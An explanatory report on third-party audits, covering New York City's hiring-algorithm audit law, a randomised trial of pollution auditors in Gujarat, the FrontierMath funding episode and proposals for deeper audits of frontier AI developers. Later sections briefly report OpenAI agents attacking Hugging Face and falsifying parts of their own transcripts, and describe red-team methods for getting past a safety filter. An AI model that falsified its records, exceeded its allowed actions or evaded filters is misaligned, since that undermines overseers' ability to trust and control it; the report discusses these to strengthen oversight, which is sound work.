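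For programs that give scores instead of choosing applicants, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. Employers rarely use the median as their cut-off. If 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply and half of each group scores above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if an employer interviews only the top 10%, that group might include 60 women and 140 men, which gives a ratio of 0.43.

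Small samples also make the ratio unreliable. If 6 of 20 women and 9 of 20 men go forward, the ratio is again 0.67, but a gap at least that large would occur about 40% of the time even if the program treated the sexes alike. Partly for this reason, auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Because the rule depends on a group's share of the data, not its size, an audit of 100,000 applications could exclude a group of 1,900 people, which is enough for a reliable ratio. Wright and colleagues found that audits had omitted 20% of impact ratios on these grounds, mostly for Indigenous groups.

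The rules specify little about the rest of the auditor's work. They leave her to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*.

### A search for 391 employers' audits

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the audits as a job seeker would. The students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer.

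| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With New York City jobs listed at the time | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Most of the employers had hired Cornell graduates or ranked among the top internship providers, so they were not typical. The researchers had also added some employers that they already knew had published an audit, which probably raised the 5% figure.

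The study cannot show that the other 95% were breaking the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for finding nothing. The right-hand column shows how the law's requirements apply to each.

| Why the students might have found nothing | Would the employer be breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but has not heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
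| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but has chosen not to publish it | Yes |
| It sends its notices to candidates by email or post | No, as far as the notice goes |
| It has posted the documents somewhere obscure | Possibly, since they must be easy to find |

An outsider cannot tell these cases apart, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". They could count the employers that had complied, but could not tell how many should have. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. Some may well have been right. But like the hospitals that decided for themselves what counted as harm, employers can leave out what an outsider would include, and here no reviewer can check the records.

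### What auditors said in interviews

Groves and colleagues invited 42 auditors and other experts and interviewed 16 of them between July and December 2023. Auditors said it was very difficult to get data from employers and vendors. They also disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor, since the law does not define independence clearly. The interviews can't show how common each problem was, and auditors have a commercial interest in a broader law. Some of the researchers also belonged to organisations that had commented publicly on the draft rules.

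According to Wright and colleagues, who worked with the same team, several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the audit. Auditors also thought that many, if not most, tools on the market fell below the four-fifths threshold.

Employers have a reason to hide poor results, because publishing them carries a bigger legal risk. At $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year, and only if the city notices. A published ratio of 0.67 is evidence that rejected applicants or a federal agency could use in a discrimination case, which might cost far more.

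### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits from 11 audit firms in 44 reports, as a single report can cover several tools or jobs.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is closer than it appears to the result of the earlier study by Wright's team, in which only 9 of 386 ratios were that low, because the first figure counts audits and the second counts individual ratios. A full audit has about 23 ratios, for two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and the 14 combinations. If low ratios were scattered at random at the rate in the earlier study, about 4 in 10 full audits would contain at least one. Neither study is strong evidence about tools in general, since employers with bad results had reason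 to keep those results out of both samples.

Missing data may matter more. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their sex or race, and the auditor had to leave them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change the results:

lowest possible selection rate = selected ÷ (applicants + unknown)

highest possible selection rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

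Suppose that another 100 people applied to the pharmacy chain without stating their sex. If all of them were women and the program rejected every one, the women's selection rate would be 60 ÷ 300, or 20%, and their impact ratio would fall to 0.44. If the program selected them all, the rate would be 53% and the ratio 1.19. The published ratio of 0.67 could therefore be much too high or much too low.

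Under these extreme assumptions, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they instead assumed that these applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

Some audits did not measure how the tool worked on real applicants. Auditors may use invented "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports relied on such data. In at least one case, a random-number generator produced the applicants' scores. Random scores give every group much the same result, regardless of how the tool would have scored real people.

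Audits of real applicants can also mislead, because the law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. The audit on the pharmacy chain's website might be based almost entirely on other companies' applicants, whom those companies judged by different cut-offs. Readers often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it.

Auditors did not apply the formula consistently. Dividing by the highest selection rate cannot produce an impact ratio above 1, but 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1. Some companies still made sweeping claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases".

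### Enforcement that waits for complaints

The city relied mostly on applicants to report violations. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief financial watchdog, published an audit of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called that enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

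The state auditors tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's general helpline, with complaints about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the responsible department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

A better helpline would have brought in more complaints, but probably not many. An applicant who finds no audit on the chain's website can't tell whether the law required one, because she doesn't know whether the chain uses a program to score her or, if it does, whether the score counted for more than her interview. Like the customer who asked the chatbot about paracetamol, she has no reason to think anything has gone wrong. The department had received extremely few complaints and had not tried to find out why.

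The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits. The state auditors went through the same companies.

| | Problems found at the same 32 companies |
|---|---|
| City department | 1 |
| State auditors | At least 17 |

The city has not confirmed the 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether the results were properly posted. The state auditors said the gap arose because city staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had the expertise to help.

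The comparison also covers only companies that had published something, because the department took their names from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The department therefore checked employers that had at least tried to comply and missed those that had hidden an audit or never commissioned one.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. Few applicants, however, could have recognised a violation. The city fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to route complaints properly, check that employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it refused to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without them, or investigate all 17 potential violations.

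Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, whereas the Comptroller found that the law allowed proactive enforcement but the department rarely used it.

### What the law achieved

Without Local Law 144, few if any of the 116 audits would be public. Gerchick's team could find the missing data and random scores, and the state auditors could check the city's work, only because employers had to post their results. The figures would be valuable even to federal officials, who normally see such numbers only after someone files a discrimination complaint.

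The law also created a market for audits. By November 2024, eleven firms had produced published audits, and three of them accounted for more than half of the reports. One of the three, DCI Consulting, employs Timko and Schmidt. A fixed formula helps keep the work manageable. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their own audit company built to automate the work. An open-ended investigation of whether a hiring process is fair would be more informative, but it would cost more and be harder for others to check.

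Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to do good inside companies, by making employers measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that other employers had turned away from the tools too, even though the city was not enforcing the law. Whether applicants benefited depends on how the people who replaced the software treated them, and nobody has measured that.

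Several of the law's weaknesses have fairly simple remedies. Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any program that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. Both pharmacy chains would then need an audit. Gerchick and colleagues would make employers register an audit with the city before they start using a tool, and would keep all audits on one public website. Inspectors could then compare the register with vendors' customer lists instead of waiting for an applicant to suspect that something was missing.

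### Changes in 2026

The city has not made these changes. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), which became law in January 2026, requires a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect the city's own employees. It does not change private employers' duties.

Enforcement may change before the law does. The department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The city has also given the department more money and staff and a research and analytics division. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) listed algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities and advised companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. An inspector would have good reason to ask for such an inventory, since it would also list the tools that an employer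 had decided were exempt.

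## Who pays the auditor: a randomised trial in Gujarat

New York's employers choose and pay the auditors who examine their hiring software. Auditors of company accounts, food safety and carbon offsets usually work on similar terms. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every market they knew of, the audited company hired its auditor directly.

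This *auditee-pays model* gives the auditor a reason to please the organisation she examines. Suppose the pharmacy chain's auditor finds that the impact ratio for women is 0.67. She could report that, or she could find grounds for dropping some of the data and report 0.82. Leniency pays if

added chance of losing the client by being honest × profit from future work > chance of exposure × cost of exposure

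If the chain's future business is worth $100,000 to her, and an honest report adds 50 percentage points to the chance of losing it, honesty costs her $50,000 on average. If being caught in a lenient report would cost her $1 million in other business, leniency still pays whenever the chance of being caught is below 5%.

Few auditors would make this calculation deliberately. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial even if they try. Even if every auditor reported what she believed, companies could still keep hiring the ones who found the least. A reputation for accuracy has some value, especially in a market with a few large audit firms, but American experience with accountants and credit rating agencies suggests that it does not keep reports reliable without a regulator's oversight.

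### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered plants with high pollution potential to commission a yearly audit. The auditor visits the plant in three seasons, measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

As safeguards, the system limited each team to 15 plants a year, barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years running, and let the board decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480 at the time) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings. The board thought the reports were useless for enforcement and hardly reviewed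 them. Industry then went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the board did not follow them up.

In 2009 the board agreed to test a different system. The researchers randomly assigned 633 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat, to the new or old rules, then dropped those that turned out not to need an audit. That left 473 plants, 233 under the new rules and 240 under the old ones.

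| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Fee | Whatever the two sides agreed | 45,000 rupees, from a common pool |
| Repeat checks | None that affected the auditor | Engineering colleges remeasured a random 20% of readings, unannounced, typically 10 days later |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

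The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods. To set the second year's pay, the researchers calculated for each pollutant

error = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) ÷ standard deviation of the repeat readings

and averaged the errors for each auditor. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Because errors in opposite directions cancel out, the average mostly picks up bias, which was what the researchers were looking for.

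Near the end of the second year, the colleges also remeasured pollution at a sample of the ordinary plants, whose auditors did not know this might happen.

### False reports and real pollution

At the ordinary plants, auditors reported that 7% of readings for particulates (soot and dust from the boiler chimney) were over the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% over it. Auditors reported most of their readings as just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it. They also reported fewer very low readings than the colleges found, perhaps because they could write down a figure just under the limit without measuring anything.

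| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |
| Auditors' particulate readings that were just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particulate readings that were just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

The reform cut false reports by about 80%, and it did this by changing how auditors reported rather than by attracting more honest ones. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two sets and found that the firms reported readings as within the limit 18 percentage points less often at the reformed plants.

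The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that ran the trial, puts the reduction at 28% and attributes it to both air and water pollutants. In the original paper, however, the fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. The overall estimate also depends a good deal on a few ordinary plants with extremely high readings, and it roughly halves if the top 1% of readings are capped. The researchers thought those readings were genuine because the plants had a record of violations.

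The share of readings within the limit rose only from 57% to 60%, which could be chance. The plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones, which had the most to fear from an honest auditor. When the board's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened to close the plant or cut off its power more than 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for readings below 1.5 times the limit.

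The new rules did not increase participation. Roughly three in ten plants filed no audit in any given year under either system.

### Why nobody knows which change worked

Every reformed plant got the same four changes, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Testing every combination would have meant splitting the plants into 16 groups of about 30, too few to measure the effects well.

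The parts also depend on one another. If an auditor gets a higher fee but no one checks her work, she can keep the extra money without taking the measurements. If she is randomly assigned but has no minimum fee, she may still be unable to afford them. And if the plant can still choose its auditor, she can gain business from a reputation for leniency, which weakens the incentive that repeat checks give her to report accurately.

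The trial provides some evidence about individual parts of the reform. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when auditors began receiving a bonus for accuracy. The researchers allowed for the existing trend, but they had no reformed plants without the bonus for comparison, so something else that changed that January could have contributed.

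In 2011 Italy stopped letting mayors appoint the auditors of their towns' accounts and began assigning auditors at random. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that the towns' budget surpluses and debt repayments improved, mainly because they collected more tax. The effect was larger where auditors had been most at risk of capture, so random assignment may be worthwhile even without the other changes tested in Gujarat.

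Gujarat adopted only part of the package. Since 2015, software has assigned auditors at random and plants have paid a fixed fee. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that the board had still not introduced repeat on-site checks four years later. Officials gave no reason, but 3ie, which helped fund the trial, suggests that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may be why. The 80% reduction comes from the trial of the full package, so the system Gujarat runs may do worse.

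India's national Environment Audit Rules of 2025 also provide for random assignment, according to TaxTMI, a legal information site. At the end of December 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change was still selecting the agency to run the scheme.

### Which AI audits have a reading to repeat

Some AI audits closely resemble a pollution audit. A second pharmacist can mark the same sample of chatbot replies, and a second auditor can recalculate a hiring program's impact ratios. AI is easier to check than wastewater in one respect. The wastewater has flowed away by the time the college arrives, but an AI operator can keep the logs and the exact version of the model so that both examiners see identical evidence.

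Much of the work at frontier developers has no comparable reading to check against. If a second assessor disagreed with METR about how deceptive an agent had been, nobody could say which of them was wrong, let alone whether either had been trying to please the company. Even in Gujarat, a single mismatch between two readings proved little, because a plant's emissions vary from day to day. The bias became clear over hundreds of readings, but an AI assessor may write only a few major reports a year, each about a different question.

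Paying assessors for accuracy would be harder still, because there is no true value to compare their findings with. The bonus would reward agreement with the second assessor, so an assessor who noticed an unusual danger might earn more by leaving it out.

It might be better to plant known faults. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which whoever commissions the work secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could add 50 wrong answers to a copy of the pharmacy's logs, or give the assessor a model trained to misbehave in a particular way. This would test whether the assessor looked carefully and reported what she found, but only for kinds of failure the regulator had thought of.

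Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. The Gujarat trial began with 42 audit firms. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI, in a handful of organisations with different specialities. A simple lottery could assign experts on deception to assess biological weapons risk. In Italy, random assignment worked better when the auditors had more expertise, and Vannutelli suggests there may be a trade-off between avoiding bias and keeping people who know the subject.

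A regulator could hold a separate lottery for each speciality, but if only two organisations are qualified, the developer will soon be assigned to each of them again. Assignments could also last several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for financial audits, where a new auditor needs time to learn the client's books.

The reform would suit New York's hiring audits much better, because more firms do the audits and the city prescribes the formula. But Gujarat's plants cut pollution because they feared what the regulator would do with an honest report. New York has no minimum impact ratio to enforce. Regulators also need staff to act on what they learn. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* notes that nearly one in five posts at India's central pollution regulator were vacant in May 2025.

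### Who else could pay

Philanthropists and the developers themselves now fund most outside assessment of frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives, each of which has drawbacks.

| Who would pay | Attraction | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | They care about losses that their policies cover, and can exclude AI from those policies |
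| A regulator, from a funding pool | The assessor does not need to please the developer | Politicians could put pressure on the regulator, which also has to recognise good work |
| Business customers in high-stakes fields | They suffer when the product fails | Each would prefer the others to pay, and they have less reason to look for harm to anyone else |
| All developers, through an industry levy | Even a small levy could pay for many more assessors | If the developers control the fund, they still choose their assessors, only jointly |
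| Several of these together | No single payer can end the assessor's funding | Payers may want different things examined, and each may leave the hard questions to the others |

Brundage and colleagues think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention, but they don't recommend any model because there is so little evidence. They wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a version of the levy. Frontier developers would pay into a common fund, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would get the first contributions from its founding members. This would be steadier than philanthropy, which the article calls unpredictable and insufficient. But the objection in the table would apply unless someone other than the developers assigned the assessors.

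Gujarat's current system suggests that who pays the auditor may matter less than who controls the payment. The plants pay for their own audits again, but they can't choose the auditor or bargain over the fee. An AI developer could pay for its own assessment if a regulator chose the assessor and set the price. Setting that price would be difficult, because the cost of an open-ended investigation is much harder to predict than the cost of testing water samples.

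### Conflicts without a fee

An assessor that charges no fee, such as METR, can still depend on the company for free use of its models and for future access. The pressure to protect that access would remain whoever funded the assessor, but a legal right to access would remove it, at least for assessments that the law covered.

Consulting creates a different problem. If the pharmacy chain's auditor had also helped to design its complaints process, she would be reviewing her own work, and a harsh report could lose her the more lucrative consulting contract. Brundage and colleagues want strict boundaries between auditing and consulting, and they want auditors to avoid depending heavily on any one client. Other professions often set the threshold at 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, which would be hard to meet in a field with so few developers. An assessor with four equal clients gets 25% of its income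 from each and would need seven to get below 15%.

Shared ownership can have a similar effect. An investor with stakes in both a developer and the company assessing it would lose money on the developer if the assessor published something damaging. Individual assessors may own shares too, since many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they examine, and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Former employees of a private company may find it hard to sell their shares quickly.

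People who move between the two sides may also be lenient with old colleagues or future employers. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, but a long one would exclude some of the few people qualified to do the work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could take on narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor with no such ties. That seems a reasonable compromise if the lead auditor knows enough to disagree with them.

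### The FrontierMath benchmark

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a set of new, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. The best models could solve about 2% of them. The next month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25%. The public learned only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

An Epoch contractor complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the contributing mathematicians had not known about the funding. More than 60 mathematicians contributed, and most had believed that only Epoch would use their problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said that the contract had prevented Epoch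 from disclosing the funding earlier.

Epoch AI gave a fuller reply in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems and the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch was still finalising as a *holdout set*. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal its involvement publicly, which it requested before the November announcement and received shortly before OpenAI announced o3. But the contract had never prevented Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and Epoch accepted that it should have been more open with them. It promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly.

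Epoch AI also defended the arrangement, saying that good problems are expensive, that it had approached several possible funders, and that it remained free to test any company's models and publish the results. Those are fair points, and nothing in the episode shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. But readers who saw the 25% score in December could not have known that OpenAI, which reported it, owned the test and had most of the answers. Disclosure at the start would have let readers allow for the conflict of interest, though it would not have removed it.

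The holdout set resembles the repeat checks in Gujarat. If a model does much better on the 250 problems whose solutions its developer has seen than on the other 50, the higher score is suspect. But 50 problems are enough to reveal only a large difference. A model that scored 25% on the 250 would have to score about 12% or less on the holdout for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Other assessors could have repeated the test with the full set, but Epoch could not give them the problems and answers without OpenAI's written permission.

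## Proposals for deeper audits: assurance levels and embedded evaluators

Even an auditor who has nothing to fear from a company needs enough access to it to reach a useful conclusion. Two proposals from 2026 would give outsiders much more access than they usually get. In January, Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of audit for frontier developers. An audit at the highest level would catch a company that was trying to deceive its auditor. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offered outside evaluators a permanent place inside the company.

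### Four levels of assurance

Financial auditors promise much less than many people think, and a clean audit does not mean that nobody has cheated. In some industries, auditors state whether they are giving "limited" or "reasonable" assurance. The AI Assurance Levels would give readers similar information about audits of frontier AI.

| | Level 1: limited | Level 2: moderate | Level 3: high | Level 4: very high |
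|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long the work runs | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuously |
| What the auditor sees | Several versions of one system, with its raw reasoning and with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Some internals of the main systems; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions and past incidents; staff in several departments | The full internals of every model; detailed logs; anything else that worries her | All the company's systems, hardware and governance |
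| What she takes on trust | The company's written statements, including how it trained the model | That the records and staff are honest | That nobody has hidden a problem very skilfully | Very little |
| What she can conclude | How one system behaves | Whether the main systems and the company's practices have serious errors | How risky the company is as a whole | That the company has not deceived her about anything important |

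At assurance level 1, the auditor has "black box" access and sees only the model's inputs and outputs. At level 3, she has "white-box" access and can inspect the weights and activations. Level 2 falls in between. Audits at levels 1 and 2 can catch honest mistakes but probably not fraud. Brundage and colleagues describe level 4 as "treaty-grade", presumably because it would have to satisfy a rival government.

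The proposal recommends level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It predicted that level 2 would be practical by mid-2026 if someone invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets.

Level 1 was the highest level anyone had achieved when Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025. Most outside evaluators could only query a model as customers do, and they usually tested it at a single point in time. Few looked at how the company made decisions. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report among the first level 1 audits.

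Some later work went deeper without clearly reaching level 2. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack read about 1,300 transcripts, but they had six days on site and had agreed not to judge OpenAI's safeguards.

Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons. A level 3 auditor would need logs with "cryptographic provenance", a mathematical way to check whether anyone has altered a record. The Hugging Face case shows why that matters, since OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. But this check can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. The work would also need a lead auditor who stayed for years and many specialist subcontractors, and the field has only a few hundred people.

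### Checking one safeguard

Suppose a developer says that a filter on its chatbot blocks 99% of dangerous requests about biological weapons.

At level 1, the auditor writes 1,000 dangerous requests that the developer has never seen and sends them to the model, first with the filter off and then with it on. With the filter off, the model refuses 400 and answers 600. Only those 600 test the filter, because the model refuses the other 400 on its own. With the filter on, 6 of the 600 still get an answer.

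The filter has therefore blocked 99% of her requests, and its true failure rate on similar requests is probably between 0.4% and 2.2%. She then tries to get past it by rewording requests, translating them or spreading them over several messages. She can report how well the filter worked on the version she tested, but she has to rely on the developer's claim that customers get the same version with the same settings.

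At level 2 she can check much more.

| What the auditor does | What she might discover |
|---|---|
| Reruns part of the developer's own test | The software that marked the answers counted some harmful ones as blocked |
| Removes each safeguard in turn | A different safeguard does most of the work |
| Reads release checklists and decision records | Someone relaxed the filter after complaints about false alarms |
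| Interviews product and policy staff | Some business customers have an exemption |
| Compares the public model's answers with the tested model's | Customers get a different model |
| Reviews past incidents | The developer never fixed a known way round the filter |

Suppose the exempt customers send 5% of all requests. If dangerous requests come evenly from all customers, the filter stops 99% of the other 95%, or about 94% overall. But people with bad intentions will look for an unfiltered route. If half of the dangerous requests come through exempt customers, the filter stops only about half of them, and the developer's claim is badly wrong even though the level 1 test was accurate.

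Even at level 2, she could miss the exemption if nobody had written it down and the staff she interviewed lied about it.

### Why audit the whole company

Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake an *abstraction error*. The auditor is right about the part she examined but wrong about the company's overall risk.

An audit can miss risks if it examines only a company's most visible model. About 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model, so an audit of OpenAI's public products would have missed them. An audit can also miss risks if it assumes that safe parts stay safe in combination. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, and tests of single agents would not have shown what hundreds could do together. Auditors can also misjudge a company that guards its public service well but stores its models' weights carelessly. According to Brundage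 and colleagues, thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

Proposals for deeper audits would have auditors examine computing hardware and governance as well as models. Records of computing use could reveal an undisclosed large training run. If a company can't say how its chips were used, it has either lost track or is hiding something. Governance includes who can approve a release, who wrote the safety documents and what pressure those writers were under. An auditor who knows that a document's author had a launch date to meet can check that document more carefully.

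The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Brundage and colleagues checked this list against the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database. It covered every entry that involved frontier AI and had done very significant harm.

That is weaker support than it appears, because the list excludes slower changes by design, such as people losing skills by relying on AI, and a database of reported incidents would probably miss those too.

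An audit of a whole company also needs standards, and those for AI are at an early stage. Without them, an auditor may only check that the company follows its own policy, however weak. American hospitals passed inspections of this kind while their reporting systems missed most of the harm to patients.

### Findings that expire

An accurate finding can become misleading within days because developers keep changing their products. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding come with a list of the conditions it depends on, and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. The finding about the filter might apply to one version of the model, with the same filter settings and no new tools. If the developer then let the chatbot search the web, the finding would lapse until someone tested the new setup.

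Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as safety culture, at long intervals. They would do extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident. Between reviews, software would monitor the public-facing service for changes.

It would be difficult to choose which changes should cancel an audit finding. Findings would seldom stay valid if every small adjustment cancelled them, but if only major releases did, a developer could exempt a few more customers from the filter and keep its good report. The auditor also needs her own way to detect changes, because a company that had weakened a safeguard would have little reason to announce it.

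### An auditor of auditors

Customers and governments would need a way to tell a good auditor from a bad one. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors had approved false accounts. After Enron collapsed, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that inspects and can punish the firms that audit listed companies.

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would give final approval to the nonprofit's standards but would not run it, in the hope that it could keep up with the industry. Accreditation would have several tiers, with endorsements for specialities. Auditors who followed good practice would get some legal protection.

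Private organisations would still do most of the audits. Governments find it hard to recruit enough experts and keep pace with new models, and Brundage and colleagues also don't want one institution to hold all the power over AI oversight.

An accrediting body might have helped in New York, where people who worked on hiring audits disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. But its entry requirements would be hard to set. Strict requirements could leave frontier developers with only two or three auditors to choose from, but customers would learn very little from an accreditation that was easy to get.

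Anthropic has proposed a related legislative framework. According to The Decoder, it would require developers of the most capable models to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop developers from picking the most lenient one. Rating evaluators fairly would be as hard as paying them for accuracy, and for the same reason.

### The developers' view of outside assessment

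The developers' industry body had described a more modest role for outsiders five months before Brundage and colleagues published their plan. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives them three possible functions:

- *confirmation*, or checking the developer's own tests and reasoning
- *robustness*, or testing the same safety claims by different methods, including attempts to defeat the safeguards
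- *supplementation*, or providing expertise and staff that the developer lacks.

One assessor might rerun the test behind the filter's 99% figure, and another might attack the filter with her own methods. A biologist might help the developer write better test questions, which could be very useful but would not give outsiders an independent conclusion to rely on.

The Forum acknowledges that these checks have limits. A reviewer who studies only the design of a test will miss mistakes in how the developer ran it. Rerunning the test can expose those mistakes, but it takes time and computing power, and it may require information that the developer wants to keep secret.

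Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures and change the scope when something worries them. The Forum's report describes a practice in which developers bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". This practice has some merit because good assessors are scarce and could waste a month on a half-trained model.

But the Forum also suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold, and developers normally measure that distance with their own tests. If those tests underestimate how close a model is to the threshold, the developer will ask for too little outside checking.

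### Evaluators with a desk at Anthropic

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI companies must slow the rate at which their models improve. Companies would struggle to trust one another's promises to slow down without a way to check them. Amodei therefore proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both how it trained its models and how the finished models behaved. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

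Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without the company's editorial control. By October, six METR employees had workspace and equipment at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic was also in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

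An evaluator embedded in a company can watch decisions as people make them. OpenAI's outside investigators had to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack weeks later, and no outsider has explained why staff advised on 27 June that the test did not need to stop. An embedded evaluator might have asked the staff for their reasons the next morning. The evaluator could also publicly report incidents that managers would have preferred to keep internal.

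### Friendships and redactions

Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, called Amodei's view of the task "extremely naive" when Krywko interviewed him. Chiodo argues that an auditor can do no more with a million documents than with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. But he also worries that evaluators with a badge and a desk will join the staff for drinks on Fridays, make friends, and then find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

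Both worries are reasonable, but the obvious remedies for one make the other worse. If evaluators moved on every few months, they would make fewer friends at the company but would also know less about it. It might work better for the evaluators on site to gather evidence and question staff, and for colleagues who had never met those staff to write the conclusions.

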